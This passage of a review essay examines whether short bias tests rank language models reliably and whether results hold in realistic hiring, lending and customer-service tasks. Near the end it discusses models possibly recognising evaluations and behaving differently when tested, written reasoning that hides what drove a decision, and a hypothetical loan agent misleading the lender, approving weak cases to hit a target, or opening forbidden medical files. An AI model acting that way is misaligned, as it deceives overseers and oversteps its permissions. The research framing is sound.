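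The study doesn't support the ranking claim, but seven models are too few to rule out a moderate link. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the 0.57 for skew could still reflect a real relationship. The researchers also counted the most negative skew as the least biased, so a model that made nearly every character a woman would have ranked as the least biased.

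Results on the longer tasks didn't predict one another either. Averaged over the three measures, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. A buyer who replaced a short test with one realistic task would therefore still not have a general fairness ranking. For example, a publisher that tested models on children's stories might not learn which one to use for English lessons.

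### Ten audits of ten models

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, rebuilt ten bias audits in a common format and ran them all on the same ten models. These models were newer and stronger, and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large. Every audit concerned gender and occupations, but the tasks varied a lot. In Marked Personas, the model describes an imaginary person. In WinoBias, it reads a sentence about two people named by their jobs and decides which of them a pronoun refers to. In a hiring probe, it chooses between two equally qualified candidates.

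Two audits, BBQ and BiasAsker, were nearly useless for comparing these models, because almost all of them kept answering "unknown" or "equal". On the other eight, Guey and colleagues report bias in every case. They then checked whether those eight put the models in a similar order, using a statistic called Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (k²(n³ − n))

Here k is the number of audits, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the audits and the average total. W is 1 if every audit gives the same order and 0 if all models have the same total. Random orders from eight audits give a W of about 0.12 on average.

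The result was a W of 0.07, slightly below what random orders would give (p = 0.83). It covers nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused every question in the hiring probe. Guey and colleagues caution that the test could miss weak agreement. But it should have detected moderate agreement, since the threshold for significance was a W of 0.23, equivalent to an average rank correlation of only about 0.12 between pairs of audits.

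A buyer who chose a model by the hiring probe alone would pick Mistral Large, which scored 0.00, the best of the nine models. But Mistral Large was the most biased model on four of the other seven audits.

A smaller study from IBM found one reason why rankings can clash. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked five models for bias about nationality, using the same list of nationalities throughout. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, but second when another language model judged its replies to loaded questions, and third on a test of how positive its writing was about each nationality. The researchers suspect that its caution explains the difference. One BBQ item describes a British friend who was rude to the guests at a party and asks who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question wasn't answerable, which BBQ marks as an error. A judge looking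 for stereotypes would probably approve. (The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, itself one of the five models in the ranking, which is another reason for care.)

### Noisy audits or different kinds of bias

Two audits can rank models differently because they measure different things, or because each is too noisy to rank models. Guey and colleagues estimated the noise by splitting each audit's questions into halves and checking whether both halves ranked the models in the same order. A reliability of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The highest scores were 0.57 for WinoBias and 0.56 for the hiring probe. Marked Personas scored 0.39, and BiasLab, their own audit, scored 0.11. Four of the ten audits had negative scores, which means they gave no usable signal.

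Noise this large limits how well any two audits can agree. By a standard formula from psychology,

expected correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reliabilities. Even if Marked Personas and BiasLab measured exactly the same trait, the formula gives an expected correlation of only √(0.39 × 0.11), or about 0.21. The poor agreement among the ten models therefore doesn't prove that the audits measure different things.

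To separate the two explanations, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. If the original ten were just too alike to rank, adding models that differ more should help. Some audits did become steadier, with Marked Personas rising to 0.71 and BiasLab to 0.22, and BBQ began to distinguish between models. But agreement between audits didn't improve. With six audits, random orders give an average W of about 0.17. W was 0.13 across all sixteen models and 0.11 among the six weaker ones. The weaker models scored as more biased than the original ten on only two of the six audits.

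The researchers take this as evidence that the audits measure different kinds of bias, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They did not run WinoBias or the hiring probe, the two most reliable audits, on the weaker models. Of the six audits they did run, only Marked Personas became reasonably reliable.

The direction of the bias is better evidence. All ten models leaned towards the stereotype on Marked Personas, and all ten leaned towards women on BiasLab, which tests whether a model agrees with pairs of mirrored statements. On the hiring probe, the models also favoured women on average. Noise is unlikely to produce such a consistent split, so these audits seem to pick up different behaviour. Still, a shift shared by all the models would not by itself change their ranking.

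Guey and colleagues repeated the study for social class and age. For class, the audits' rankings of the models again showed little agreement (W = 0.10), although the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. For age, the rankings agreed more than expected by chance (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). That result covers only seven models, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out audits that barely distinguished between models.

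### Medicine, law and hiring

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on twelve datasets chosen to be closer to real use, including medical exam questions, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and résumés paired with job descriptions. For the résumés, they changed only identity details, such as gender and ethnicity, and compared acceptance rates. They converted every result to a fairness score between 0 and 1 and concluded that bias doesn't carry over predictably from one domain to another.

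BBQ was one of the twelve datasets, so the published scores can also be used to check how well a short test predicts results on the others. The table gives the rank correlation between BBQ and four other tasks, first for all eight models and then without the three small Llama models.

| Task | All eight models | Without the Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Medical questions | 0.75 | 0.05 |
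| Education | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Legal cases | −0.70 | −0.05 |

The 0.83 correlation for résumé screening is some of the best support for the ranking claim. But it comes mostly from the gap between the Llama models, which did badly on both tasks, and the rest. Among the other five models, which a company would be more likely to consider using for hiring, BBQ scores do little to predict the order in résumé screening. An estimate from five models is very rough, though, so there could still be a useful correlation.

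The negative figure for legal cases has the same source. The Llama models looked fairest on these cases, but their accuracy scores (macro-F1) were only 12% to 25%, compared with 46% to 60% for the closed models. As with German Credit, a model that can't do the task may be unable to treat groups very differently.

Mekky and colleagues also report that the ranking changes when tasks with more serious harms count for more. Their comparison appears to contain a mistake, because the column labelled as an unweighted average matches each model's BBQ score. The comparison is therefore between BBQ and the weighted average of all twelve datasets. GPT-4.1 came second on BBQ and fifth on the weighted average.

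### When bias does carry over

The dispute began with word embeddings, which earlier language systems used to represent each word as a list of numbers. Researchers measured bias in embeddings by checking, for example, whether male words were closer to career words than female words were. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether such measurements predicted bias in systems built on the embeddings. They made embeddings more or less biased, then used them in systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation between the embedding measurements and bias in the systems.

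Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the tests being compared often concerned different stereotypes. For example, one of the embedding tests was about maths and the arts, while the pronoun test was about jobs. With the original word lists, they too found almost no relationship (rank correlations between −0.22 and 0.11). When they took the words from the pronoun test, the correlations rose to between 0.83 and 0.91. For gender bias in hate speech detection, matching the words didn't help much, and no correlation exceeded 0.33.

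In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) then found strong carry-over in modern language models. They tested two Llama 3 models, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on WinoBias, first by checking which occupation each model gave the higher probability as a continuation, then by posing the same kind of problem as a multiple-choice question. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The correlation between these figures before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in every model. On a version of BBQ, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

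Sivakumar and colleagues measured a different correlation from Lum and colleagues, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model. They found that a model that links carpenters with men before prompting still does so afterwards. Lum and colleagues compared models with one another, which is what the ranking claim is about.

The ranking of the models can change even when the correlation within each model is high, because correlation ignores the overall size of the bias. If prompting halves one model's bias for every occupation, the correlation for that model is 1, but the model can go from more biased to less biased than another whose bias barely changed. Something like this happened in the Apple study. The table gives each model's average bias in percentage points.

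| Model | Before prompting | With solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 |

Llama 3 8B went from the most biased of the four models to the second least biased. Llama 3 70B started as the least biased by a wide margin and remained the least biased, which fits the pattern in *HALF* that large differences between models are more likely to persist when the task changes.

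The Apple tasks also stayed close to the original test, with the same sentences and the same question about a pronoun. Lum and colleagues' data suggest that this similarity matters. They averaged ten wordings of each prompt and compared occupations within each Llama 2 model. Stereotype scores on the short test correlated with those for personas at 0.67 to 0.89, but correlated negatively with those for bedtime stories. Across models, the correlation between the short test and personas had been −0.36. So a model's associations with particular jobs can carry over to some kinds of writing and not to others, and even where they do, the short test may not show which model is the most biased.

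### Why detection is easier than ranking

A test can detect a bias by showing that a model's score differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Ranking two models requires measuring the difference between them, which may be much smaller than the bias they share. On Marked Personas, nine of the ten models scored between 0.50 and 0.75. All nine almost certainly leaned towards the stereotype, but 40 questions are too few to rank them.

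Guey and colleagues' claim that eight audits detected bias is somewhat too strong. They averaged the absolute values of the models' scores, and that average is above zero even if the scores are pure noise. In two of the audits, the reference letters and a set of yes-or-no decisions called Discrim-Eval, the average direction was about as likely to flip as to hold when the researchers resampled the questions. A third audit showed a bias too small to matter. The other five had a clear direction, which is still good evidence that these models treat men and women differently in at least some settings.

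More questions would make each ranking steadier. If an audit has reliability r and the tester wants r*, the audit must become longer by a factor of

r*(1 − r) / (r(1 − r*))

The hiring probe has 12 questions and a reliability of 0.557. It would need about 38 questions, or about 3.2 times as many, to reach a reliability of 0.8. Marked Personas would need about 248 and BiasLab about 1,000.

Adult has tens of thousands of rows, so a careful tester could probably use it to rank models much more reliably than these audits can. But predicting a person's income would still be a different task from writing a reference letter. The ranking may also depend on the measure, as it did for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A lender whose task closely resembles Adult has some reason to hope that a large difference between two models will carry over to that task, given what Katô and Miyao found when the test matched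 the target. A buyer who wants an assistant for general office work has much less reason to hope so, and would learn more by running both models on a sample of that work.

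## How one model's bias changes when the task becomes realistic

A company that has already chosen its model needs to know whether a result from a short test still holds once the prompt contains the company's own policies and a real applicant's record. Researchers study this by keeping the model fixed and changing the setting. Their results provide evidence on whether test results hold in practice (the same-use claim) and whether fixes still work there (the mitigation claim).

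A result can change when the task becomes realistic for at least five reasons: the test leaves out context, real records reveal identity indirectly, the real task calls for open-ended writing, the finished product refuses some requests, or the model recognises that it is being tested. A tabular task could expose only some of these problems.

### Missing context: hiring for a named company

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models from Google and Mistral screen job applicants. Each model read one résumé at a time and decided whether to interview the person. The résumés came from 111 people in information technology. The researchers changed only the names and pronouns, so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or a white candidate, and from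 a man or a woman. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the paired versions.

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was only a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another explicitly prohibited both favouring and disfavouring disadvantaged groups. These instructions seemed to work in a plain test, where the gap between Black and white candidates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models.

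The researchers then added the name of a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in place, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the prompt also asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, the gaps in these three models disappeared. They came back when the prompt limited acceptance to roughly the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet in that condition because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. The gaps reached 12 points on average across the four instructions, and up to 15 points for some individual instructions. Gaps between men and women followed the same pattern but were generally smaller.

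Part of the change may have a simple cause. The realistic prompts also made the open models stricter, as their overall interview rates show.

| Model | Plain test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% |

A model that approves nearly everyone has few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. GPT-3.5's tiny gaps on German Credit had a similar cause. The company details may therefore have revealed an existing bias that the plain test could barely detect, rather than creating a new one. In either case, an employer whose prompts included such details would get the larger gap.

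Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasons in the conditions where interview rates differed. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. One described a long military career in IT. The model's reasoning treated those skills as transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but counted the same background against the candidate and led to a rejection when the name was Todd Baker. This is a problem for fixes that check a model's reasoning, such as Hall and colleagues' fairness reward model, which responded largely to reasoning steps that named a group.

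A tester could measure the effect of missing context by adding a bank's name and lending policy to the rows of German Credit, or by telling the model to approve only the safest tenth of applicants, and then checking whether the gap between men and women changes. The tester would need to use the actual lender's wording, because the effects of added details were hard to predict in the hiring study. Even that study was only partly realistic, since its prompts generally lacked a detailed job description.

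### The direction of the bias

Every gap that the realistic details produced favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting those passages left the gaps about as large. A description of Palantir, a data company, produced gaps in the same direction.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested both ways, and its bias reversed. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, it labelled a much larger share of men than of women in Adult as high earners, but as a recruiter it favoured women. Anyone predicting its hiring decisions from its gap on Adult would have wrongly expected women to be disadvantaged.

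Other hiring tests have also found models favouring women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark called JobFair, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. But *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of hiring bias reversed between model generations. An employer who relies on an audit of last year's model may therefore be wrong about which group the current model favours.

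The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them older or small, estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Some of that gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic". In a smaller experiment with otherwise identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it played a senior recruiter.

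The salary estimates are biased in the same direction as the income predictions on Adult, while many interview decisions are biased in the opposite direction. A single model can show both patterns. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Nghiem and co-workers in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B favored women when choosing among job candidates but assigned women lower salaries than equally qualified men. The first task presented several candidates at once and the second presented one at a time, so the number of candidates may have affected the results as well as the question.

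These results fit the view that a model can have learned about the pay gap without using it against women in a decision. They also count against the disposition claim, because if the gap on Adult came from a general bias against women, the same model should not prefer them for interviews.

### A fix inside the model

Since instructions in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing how the model processes the text. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its layers. The fix works as follows:

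1. Run the model on many short scenarios that differ only in the person's gender, and average the activations for each gender.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, along which the activations for men and women differ.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two averages along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads or writes anything, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest alone.

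Written as a formula, the activations v become

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose that the average position is 3 for women and −1 for men. The midpoint is then 1, so a passage at 3 moves to 1, and so does a passage at −1. The researchers did the same for race and applied both corrections at every layer.

The fix always reduced the gaps in the four open models to under 2.5 percentage points, and usually to under 1. This is some of the best evidence for the mitigation claim, because the directions came from short synthetic scenarios but the fix worked on real résumés. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was a college affiliation. Adult rows with the sex field swapped could in principle also supply such a direction, but Karvonen and Marks did not try this.

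The fix lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 0.5 points or less in two of the models, but by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic test, it also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate from 54% to 67%. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured half of the candidates to the level of the others would add only 6 points to the overall rate, so the fix must also have made the model more lenient. The fix requires access to a model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't apply it.

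### Indirect signs of identity: colleges and ways of speaking

A résumé can indicate a candidate's race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory indicated white ones. The open models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The colleges may also differ in reputation, but the race correction shrank the gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race.

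Conversations contain subtler signs of identity. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on rating customer-service workers from call transcripts, a job that companies already give to language models. The test used 3,000 real transcripts and 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker acknowledged the customer's concern. The researchers changed one thing about a transcript and counted how often the answer flipped. Averaged over all 13 kinds of change, including some unrelated to identity, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows some of the changes separately, averaged over the models.

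| What changed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same transcript again) | 3.8% |
| Name, suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name, suggesting another religion | 6.3% |
| Name and pronouns, suggesting another gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness of the wording | 6.9% |
| Formality of the wording | 7.1% |
| Name plus religious expressions | 9.2% |
| Name plus cultural or language cues | 9.7% |
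| Past performance scores added | 9.0% |
| Notes from earlier coaching added | 16.4% |

Changing the name flipped only 2 to 3 percentage points more answers than running the model again, and slightly fewer than changing the politeness. That is weak evidence of bias against any group, since the models may just be sensitive to small edits. Language cues, such as a few words of Spanish for a Hispanic worker or "Inshallah" for a Muslim one, had a larger effect. But they are also bigger edits, and an automatic check initially rejected a fifth of the ethnicity and religion versions because their meaning had changed. After the researchers replaced or dropped those versions, human reviewers judged that 98% of the edited transcripts with language cues kept the original meaning.

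A flip rate doesn't show which group the changes favour. If 3% of answers change in women's favour and 3% change against them, the flip rate is 6% but the average gap is zero. These flip rates therefore aren't comparable with the 12-point gap in interview rates.

The coaching notes had the largest effect. One unfair review may affect a worker's next review, because the notes from the first become part of the prompt for the second. A test that scores each record only once would miss this carryover.

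Instructions to be fair worked somewhat better here than in the hiring tests. They lowered the flip rate by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in seven of the eight models tested and raised it slightly in the eighth.

A table can reveal the effect of indirect signs that fit into a field, such as a college, a first name or a postcode. Testing the effect of dialect or religious expressions requires actual text, because fields don't capture how somebody speaks.

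### Open-ended output: memos and stories

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write about men and women who were either Christian or Muslim and worked as chief executives, nurses, engineers or teachers. They used four kinds of prompt, with several wordings of each, to collect 3,200 texts, and counted those that contained words from a list of stereotypes. Under a simple audit rule, the model fails if more than 5% of the texts about any one group contain such words.

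| Kind of text | Rate for the worst group |
|---|---|
| Human resources memo | 4% |
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |

The model passed for all four groups when it wrote memos and failed for all four when it continued stories. An auditor who used only one of those prompts could have reported either result, depending on which one they chose. Each rate is based on about 200 texts, so the margin of error around the 5% threshold is at least 3 points. Chance could explain the difference between 4% and 6.5%, but not the difference between memos and stories.

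However, this rule measures how much stereotyped language the model produces, not whether it treats groups unequally. When Vladimirova and colleagues combined the four kinds of text, the groups had nearly identical results. A story also has more room to describe a character than a memo does, and a word list can't distinguish a stereotype from a character who objects to one. The audit shows that the amount of stereotyping varies with the format, but not that the realistic format widened a gap between groups.

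Other tests of open-ended writing are designed to elicit bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites its questions to focus on subjects where bias is more likely, such as parental care in tests for sex bias. It can also replace an explicit mention of a group with a first name, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. This should find biases that a fixed list of questions would miss, but the share of biased answers won't match the share in ordinary use.

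A tabular task cannot reveal this kind of problem if the model answers only with "yes", "no" or a number. A tester could ask the model to explain its prediction, but the wording of the explanation may reflect the prompt more than the model. In Keita and colleagues' study, the models described the female versions of a résumé with warmer adjectives, but the difference shrank sharply once the researchers excluded words they had written into the résumés.

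### Refusals and the rest of the product

Most researchers send their questions straight to a model, but customers usually reach it through a product. The company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. It may also add facts about the user from earlier conversations. Filters can then block the request or replace the answer. Any of these additions can widen or narrow a gap between groups, even though the model stays the same.

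Many audits discard refusals, so they can miss bias in who gets an answer. Suppose an assistant answers 98 of 100 questions from one religious group and 80 of 100 similar questions from another, and all its answers are equally good. An audit of the answers alone would find no bias, although the assistant refuses the second group ten times as often. Vladimirova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khorramrouz and Levy, which found that refusal rates differ by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Their own audit provides no evidence of this, because Qwen refused almost nothing.

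Raman, Shen and colleagues (*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, 2025) argue that nobody can define a fair outcome in advance for a system with so many uses. They propose separate duties for the companies that provide these systems and those that deploy them. It makes sense to divide testing the same way, because a lender can test its own prompts and filters, but only the provider of a widely used chatbot can see how it treats users across millions of conversations.

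OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compares ChatGPT's answers to the same request from users with different names. Another language model and human raters judged whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes, and the model sometimes disagreed completely with the humans. Asked for the fastest man alive, ChatGPT named a comic-book hero to a user called Holly and the sprinter Usain Bolt to one called Khadijah. The AI grader gave this difference a harmful-stereotype score of 0.88, while the human score was about zero. The researchers picked this example for its large disagreement, so it isn't typical. But it shows why a developer that uses AI to grade conversations needs to check the grades against human judgment.

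Developers' other published measurements are harder to apply to unequal treatment. Fox News reported on an OpenAI study in which the GPT-5 models showed less political bias than earlier ones, but political slant differs from how a model treats women or Muslims. Some developers report BBQ scores, which measure bias between social groups, while Vladimirova and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's technical report has little or no explicit discussion of such bias.

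A tester could send tabular records through the finished product and count refusals by group. That would show whether the product refuses to score some groups more often than others, which matters to a lender. It wouldn't show how the product responds to a question about prayer or pregnancy.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Lukk's benchmark, FairFund-Bench, provides the main evidence that bias in current models is small. It gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, requests for help with rent, medical bills or education from people whose names suggested their race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, or divided $10,000 among them. The average demographic effect in every model was between 0.03 and 0.08 standard deviations, well below the 0.20 that researchers conventionally call small. The reason for the need mattered far more.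 People who had lost their income through no fault of their own received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own problem.

Gaps of that size are hard to reconcile with the hiring results. If a model's scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations changes the share of people above a cut-off by about 3 percentage points at most, not 12. The two studies used different models, prompts and decisions, so neither refutes the other. A model that divides charity fairly may not hire fairly.

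Lukk also tested whether the models behave differently when a test is obvious. In the transparent version, the requests were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, the people also had different stories, and Lukk rotated the names among the stories so that no group always had the most moving one. The typical model split the money equally in every transparent test of race or gender, but in the disguised version it did so in 2% of race tests and 28% of gender tests. The average gap rose from $36 to $121 for race and from $25 to $102 for gender.

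How large that change is depends on the comparison. The gaps were three to four times as large, but when four people share $10,000 equally, $121 is about 5% of each share. Lukk's consistency score, which compares the change with how much the payments vary overall, was between 0.85 and 0.95 out of 1. Some of the increase may also be noise. The $121 is an average of the absolute size of each model's gap, so random differences raise it instead of cancelling out, and a model that splits the money equally has no such differences.

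As in the hiring studies, the direction of bias was not stable. When rating single requests, the models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian people over white people. When ranking requests side by side, they put Asian people slightly behind white people and showed no clear difference between Black and white people.

The models may split equally because they recognise an audit or because they learned from similar tests during training. Equal splitting may also be the right answer when two people have exactly the same need, as Lukk points out, although that wouldn't explain why gaps appear once the stories differ. Developers face the same uncertainty in other safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside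 evidence that the model can recognise evaluations.

A tabular task could reveal part of this effect. A tester could show a model pairs of loan records that differ only in sex, then mix the same records among others that differ in many fields. If men and women fared equally in the obvious pairs but not in the mixed set, the first result would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in practice. The tester couldn't tell from the answers whether the model had detected a test or was repeating a pattern learned in training.

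Recognition seems less of a problem for the usual Adult test, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were familiar with the dataset and still showed large gaps between men and women on it. If training has taught models to treat people equally in obvious fairness tests, it doesn't seem to have taught them to do so when guessing people's incomes.

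## Whether fairness scores say anything about a model's other values

The hiring results already count against the idea that a gap on Adult shows a general low regard for women. A broader form of the disposition claim matters more to people who worry about frontier models. They want to know whether a model tells the truth, stays within its permissions and avoids harming people, and a fairness score would be very useful if it were a cheap sign of those things. For that, three premises have to hold:

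1. The model has stable values, so it weighs people, norms and goals in much the same way when the wording, format and task change.
2. Its answers on the table express those values, and not just its knowledge or its habits with yes-or-no questions.
3. The same values govern its other behaviour, or at least tend to accompany the values that do.

Even if each premise is partly true, the link between the score and the model's other values weakens with each step. To use invented and probably generous figures, suppose that a tabular score correlates at 0.6 with how fairly the model tends to treat people, that this fairness correlates at 0.6 with the model's values in general, and that those values correlate at 0.6 with its honesty in office work. If each link depends only on the one before it, the score's correlation with honesty is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

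### What models say they value and what they choose

One way to look for stable values is to ask a model what it values, then give it decisions in which those values conflict. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard 40-item questionnaire measured how strongly each model endorsed ten basic values from psychology, such as security, benevolence and power. For the decisions, the researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had language models write possible actions, each reflecting one of the ten values. The tested model chose among four of these actions at a time.

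Each model had two profiles of ten numbers, one for the values it endorsed and one for the values it chose. The correlation between the two profiles was 0.32 on average. Among 47 people who answered the questionnaire and a sample of the decisions, it was 0.41.

This is weaker evidence against stable values than it seems. The correlation of 0.32 was calculated across only ten values, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models hardly narrows the interval, because the models gave similar answers. People also did only slightly better, and few would conclude from that result that people have no values.

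The models' choices were very steady. Rewording the prompt shifted the choice frequencies by about 2.5% of their average, compared with 9.3% for the questionnaire scores. A defender of the disposition claim could therefore blame the questionnaire and point out that a tabular test collects choices.

However, the steadiness may come from the options the models were given. Any two models' choice profiles correlated at 0.99 or more, as did the models' average profile and the human one. Perhaps the action written to show benevolence is usually better advice than the one written to show power. If models do share nearly identical values, those values can't explain why models differ so much on Adult, where DeepSeek-v3.2's opportunity gap between the sexes was more than three times Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

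Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared general principles with particular cases. One of their 23 opening questions asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. A follow-up describes a nurse walking into a room and asks the model to choose "she" or "he". For each principle, the researchers calculated

deviation = |share of scenarios in which the model follows the principle − share of general questions in which it endorses it|

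A model that endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings of the question and follows it in six of ten scenarios has a deviation of 0.3. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about equality and fairness, the averages were 0.203 and 0.248, the lowest of the five categories for both models, although only five opening questions were in that category.

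Some of these deviations aren't inconsistent. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of its scenarios a car must hit two people to spare five. Someone with firm principles could answer the two differently.

Smaller models answer questions about values less consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 206 questions from the World Values Survey to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded answers from the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole option, and the text the model wrote. With all three methods, many answers changed when the researchers altered the style of the prompt or the order and labels of the options, though larger models' answers changed less.

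Shen and colleagues also had the models rate actions. In the scenario for a question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests taking in elderly parents, and the two possible actions are agreeing and proposing a nearby care home. The correlation between the stated value and the rating of the matching action was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. A person can love their family and still prefer the care home, so even a model with stable values would show a correlation well below 1.

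### Steady priorities within one kind of decision

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used decisions that look much more like a tabular task. The model chose between two options, each described by four fields rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the fields were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other versions were about public policies and software. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one field.

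From 400 training problems, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave each field:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's advantage over B on field f (from −2 to 2), and β_f is the weight of that field. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1.0, and β₀ is 0. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and one level worse on safety, the right-hand side is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the model should choose A about 62% of the time, with efficacy as the deciding field.

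The models clearly weren't choosing at random. Across four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, the fitted equations predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant field, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models almost never named that field as the deciding one.

The models were worse at identifying which field decided their choices. The field a model named as most important matched the equation's deciding field only 61.0% of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, Freedman and Toni deleted one field at a time to test which had more effect on the choice. Deleting the equation's field changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while deleting the model's field changed it in 36.0%.

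This supports the first premise well within a single kind of decision. A model can have priorities steady enough to predict its next choice between two records, and a tabular test may well detect them. But Freedman and Toni fitted a separate equation for each topic, and they don't claim that the pattern extends beyond artificial choices between pairs. Safety was a field for both drugs and policies, but their results don't show whether a model that puts safety first when choosing drugs also does so when choosing policies.

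### What a one-line answer leaves out

The second premise is that the answers express values. A gap on Adult may partly reflect what the model knows about wages, and the format of the question can also affect the answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports tests of reward models, which score possible answers during an assistant's training so that the training can favour those with higher scores. One reward model, INF-ORM-70B, gave the morally acceptable of two actions the higher score in 39.4% of pairs with one prompt template and 99.6% with another that stated the instruction explicitly. A tester who had used only the first template would have concluded that the model had very poor moral judgment.

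Even with a perfect prompt, a one-line classification gives most values no chance to appear. Consider a model that a lender has put in charge of a folder of loan applications. The lender wants 50 approvals by the evening, has told the model not to open the applicants' medical files, and expects a summary at the end. The model could:

- mislead the lender about how it made its decisions;
- approve weak applications to reach the target;
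- open the medical files because they would help;
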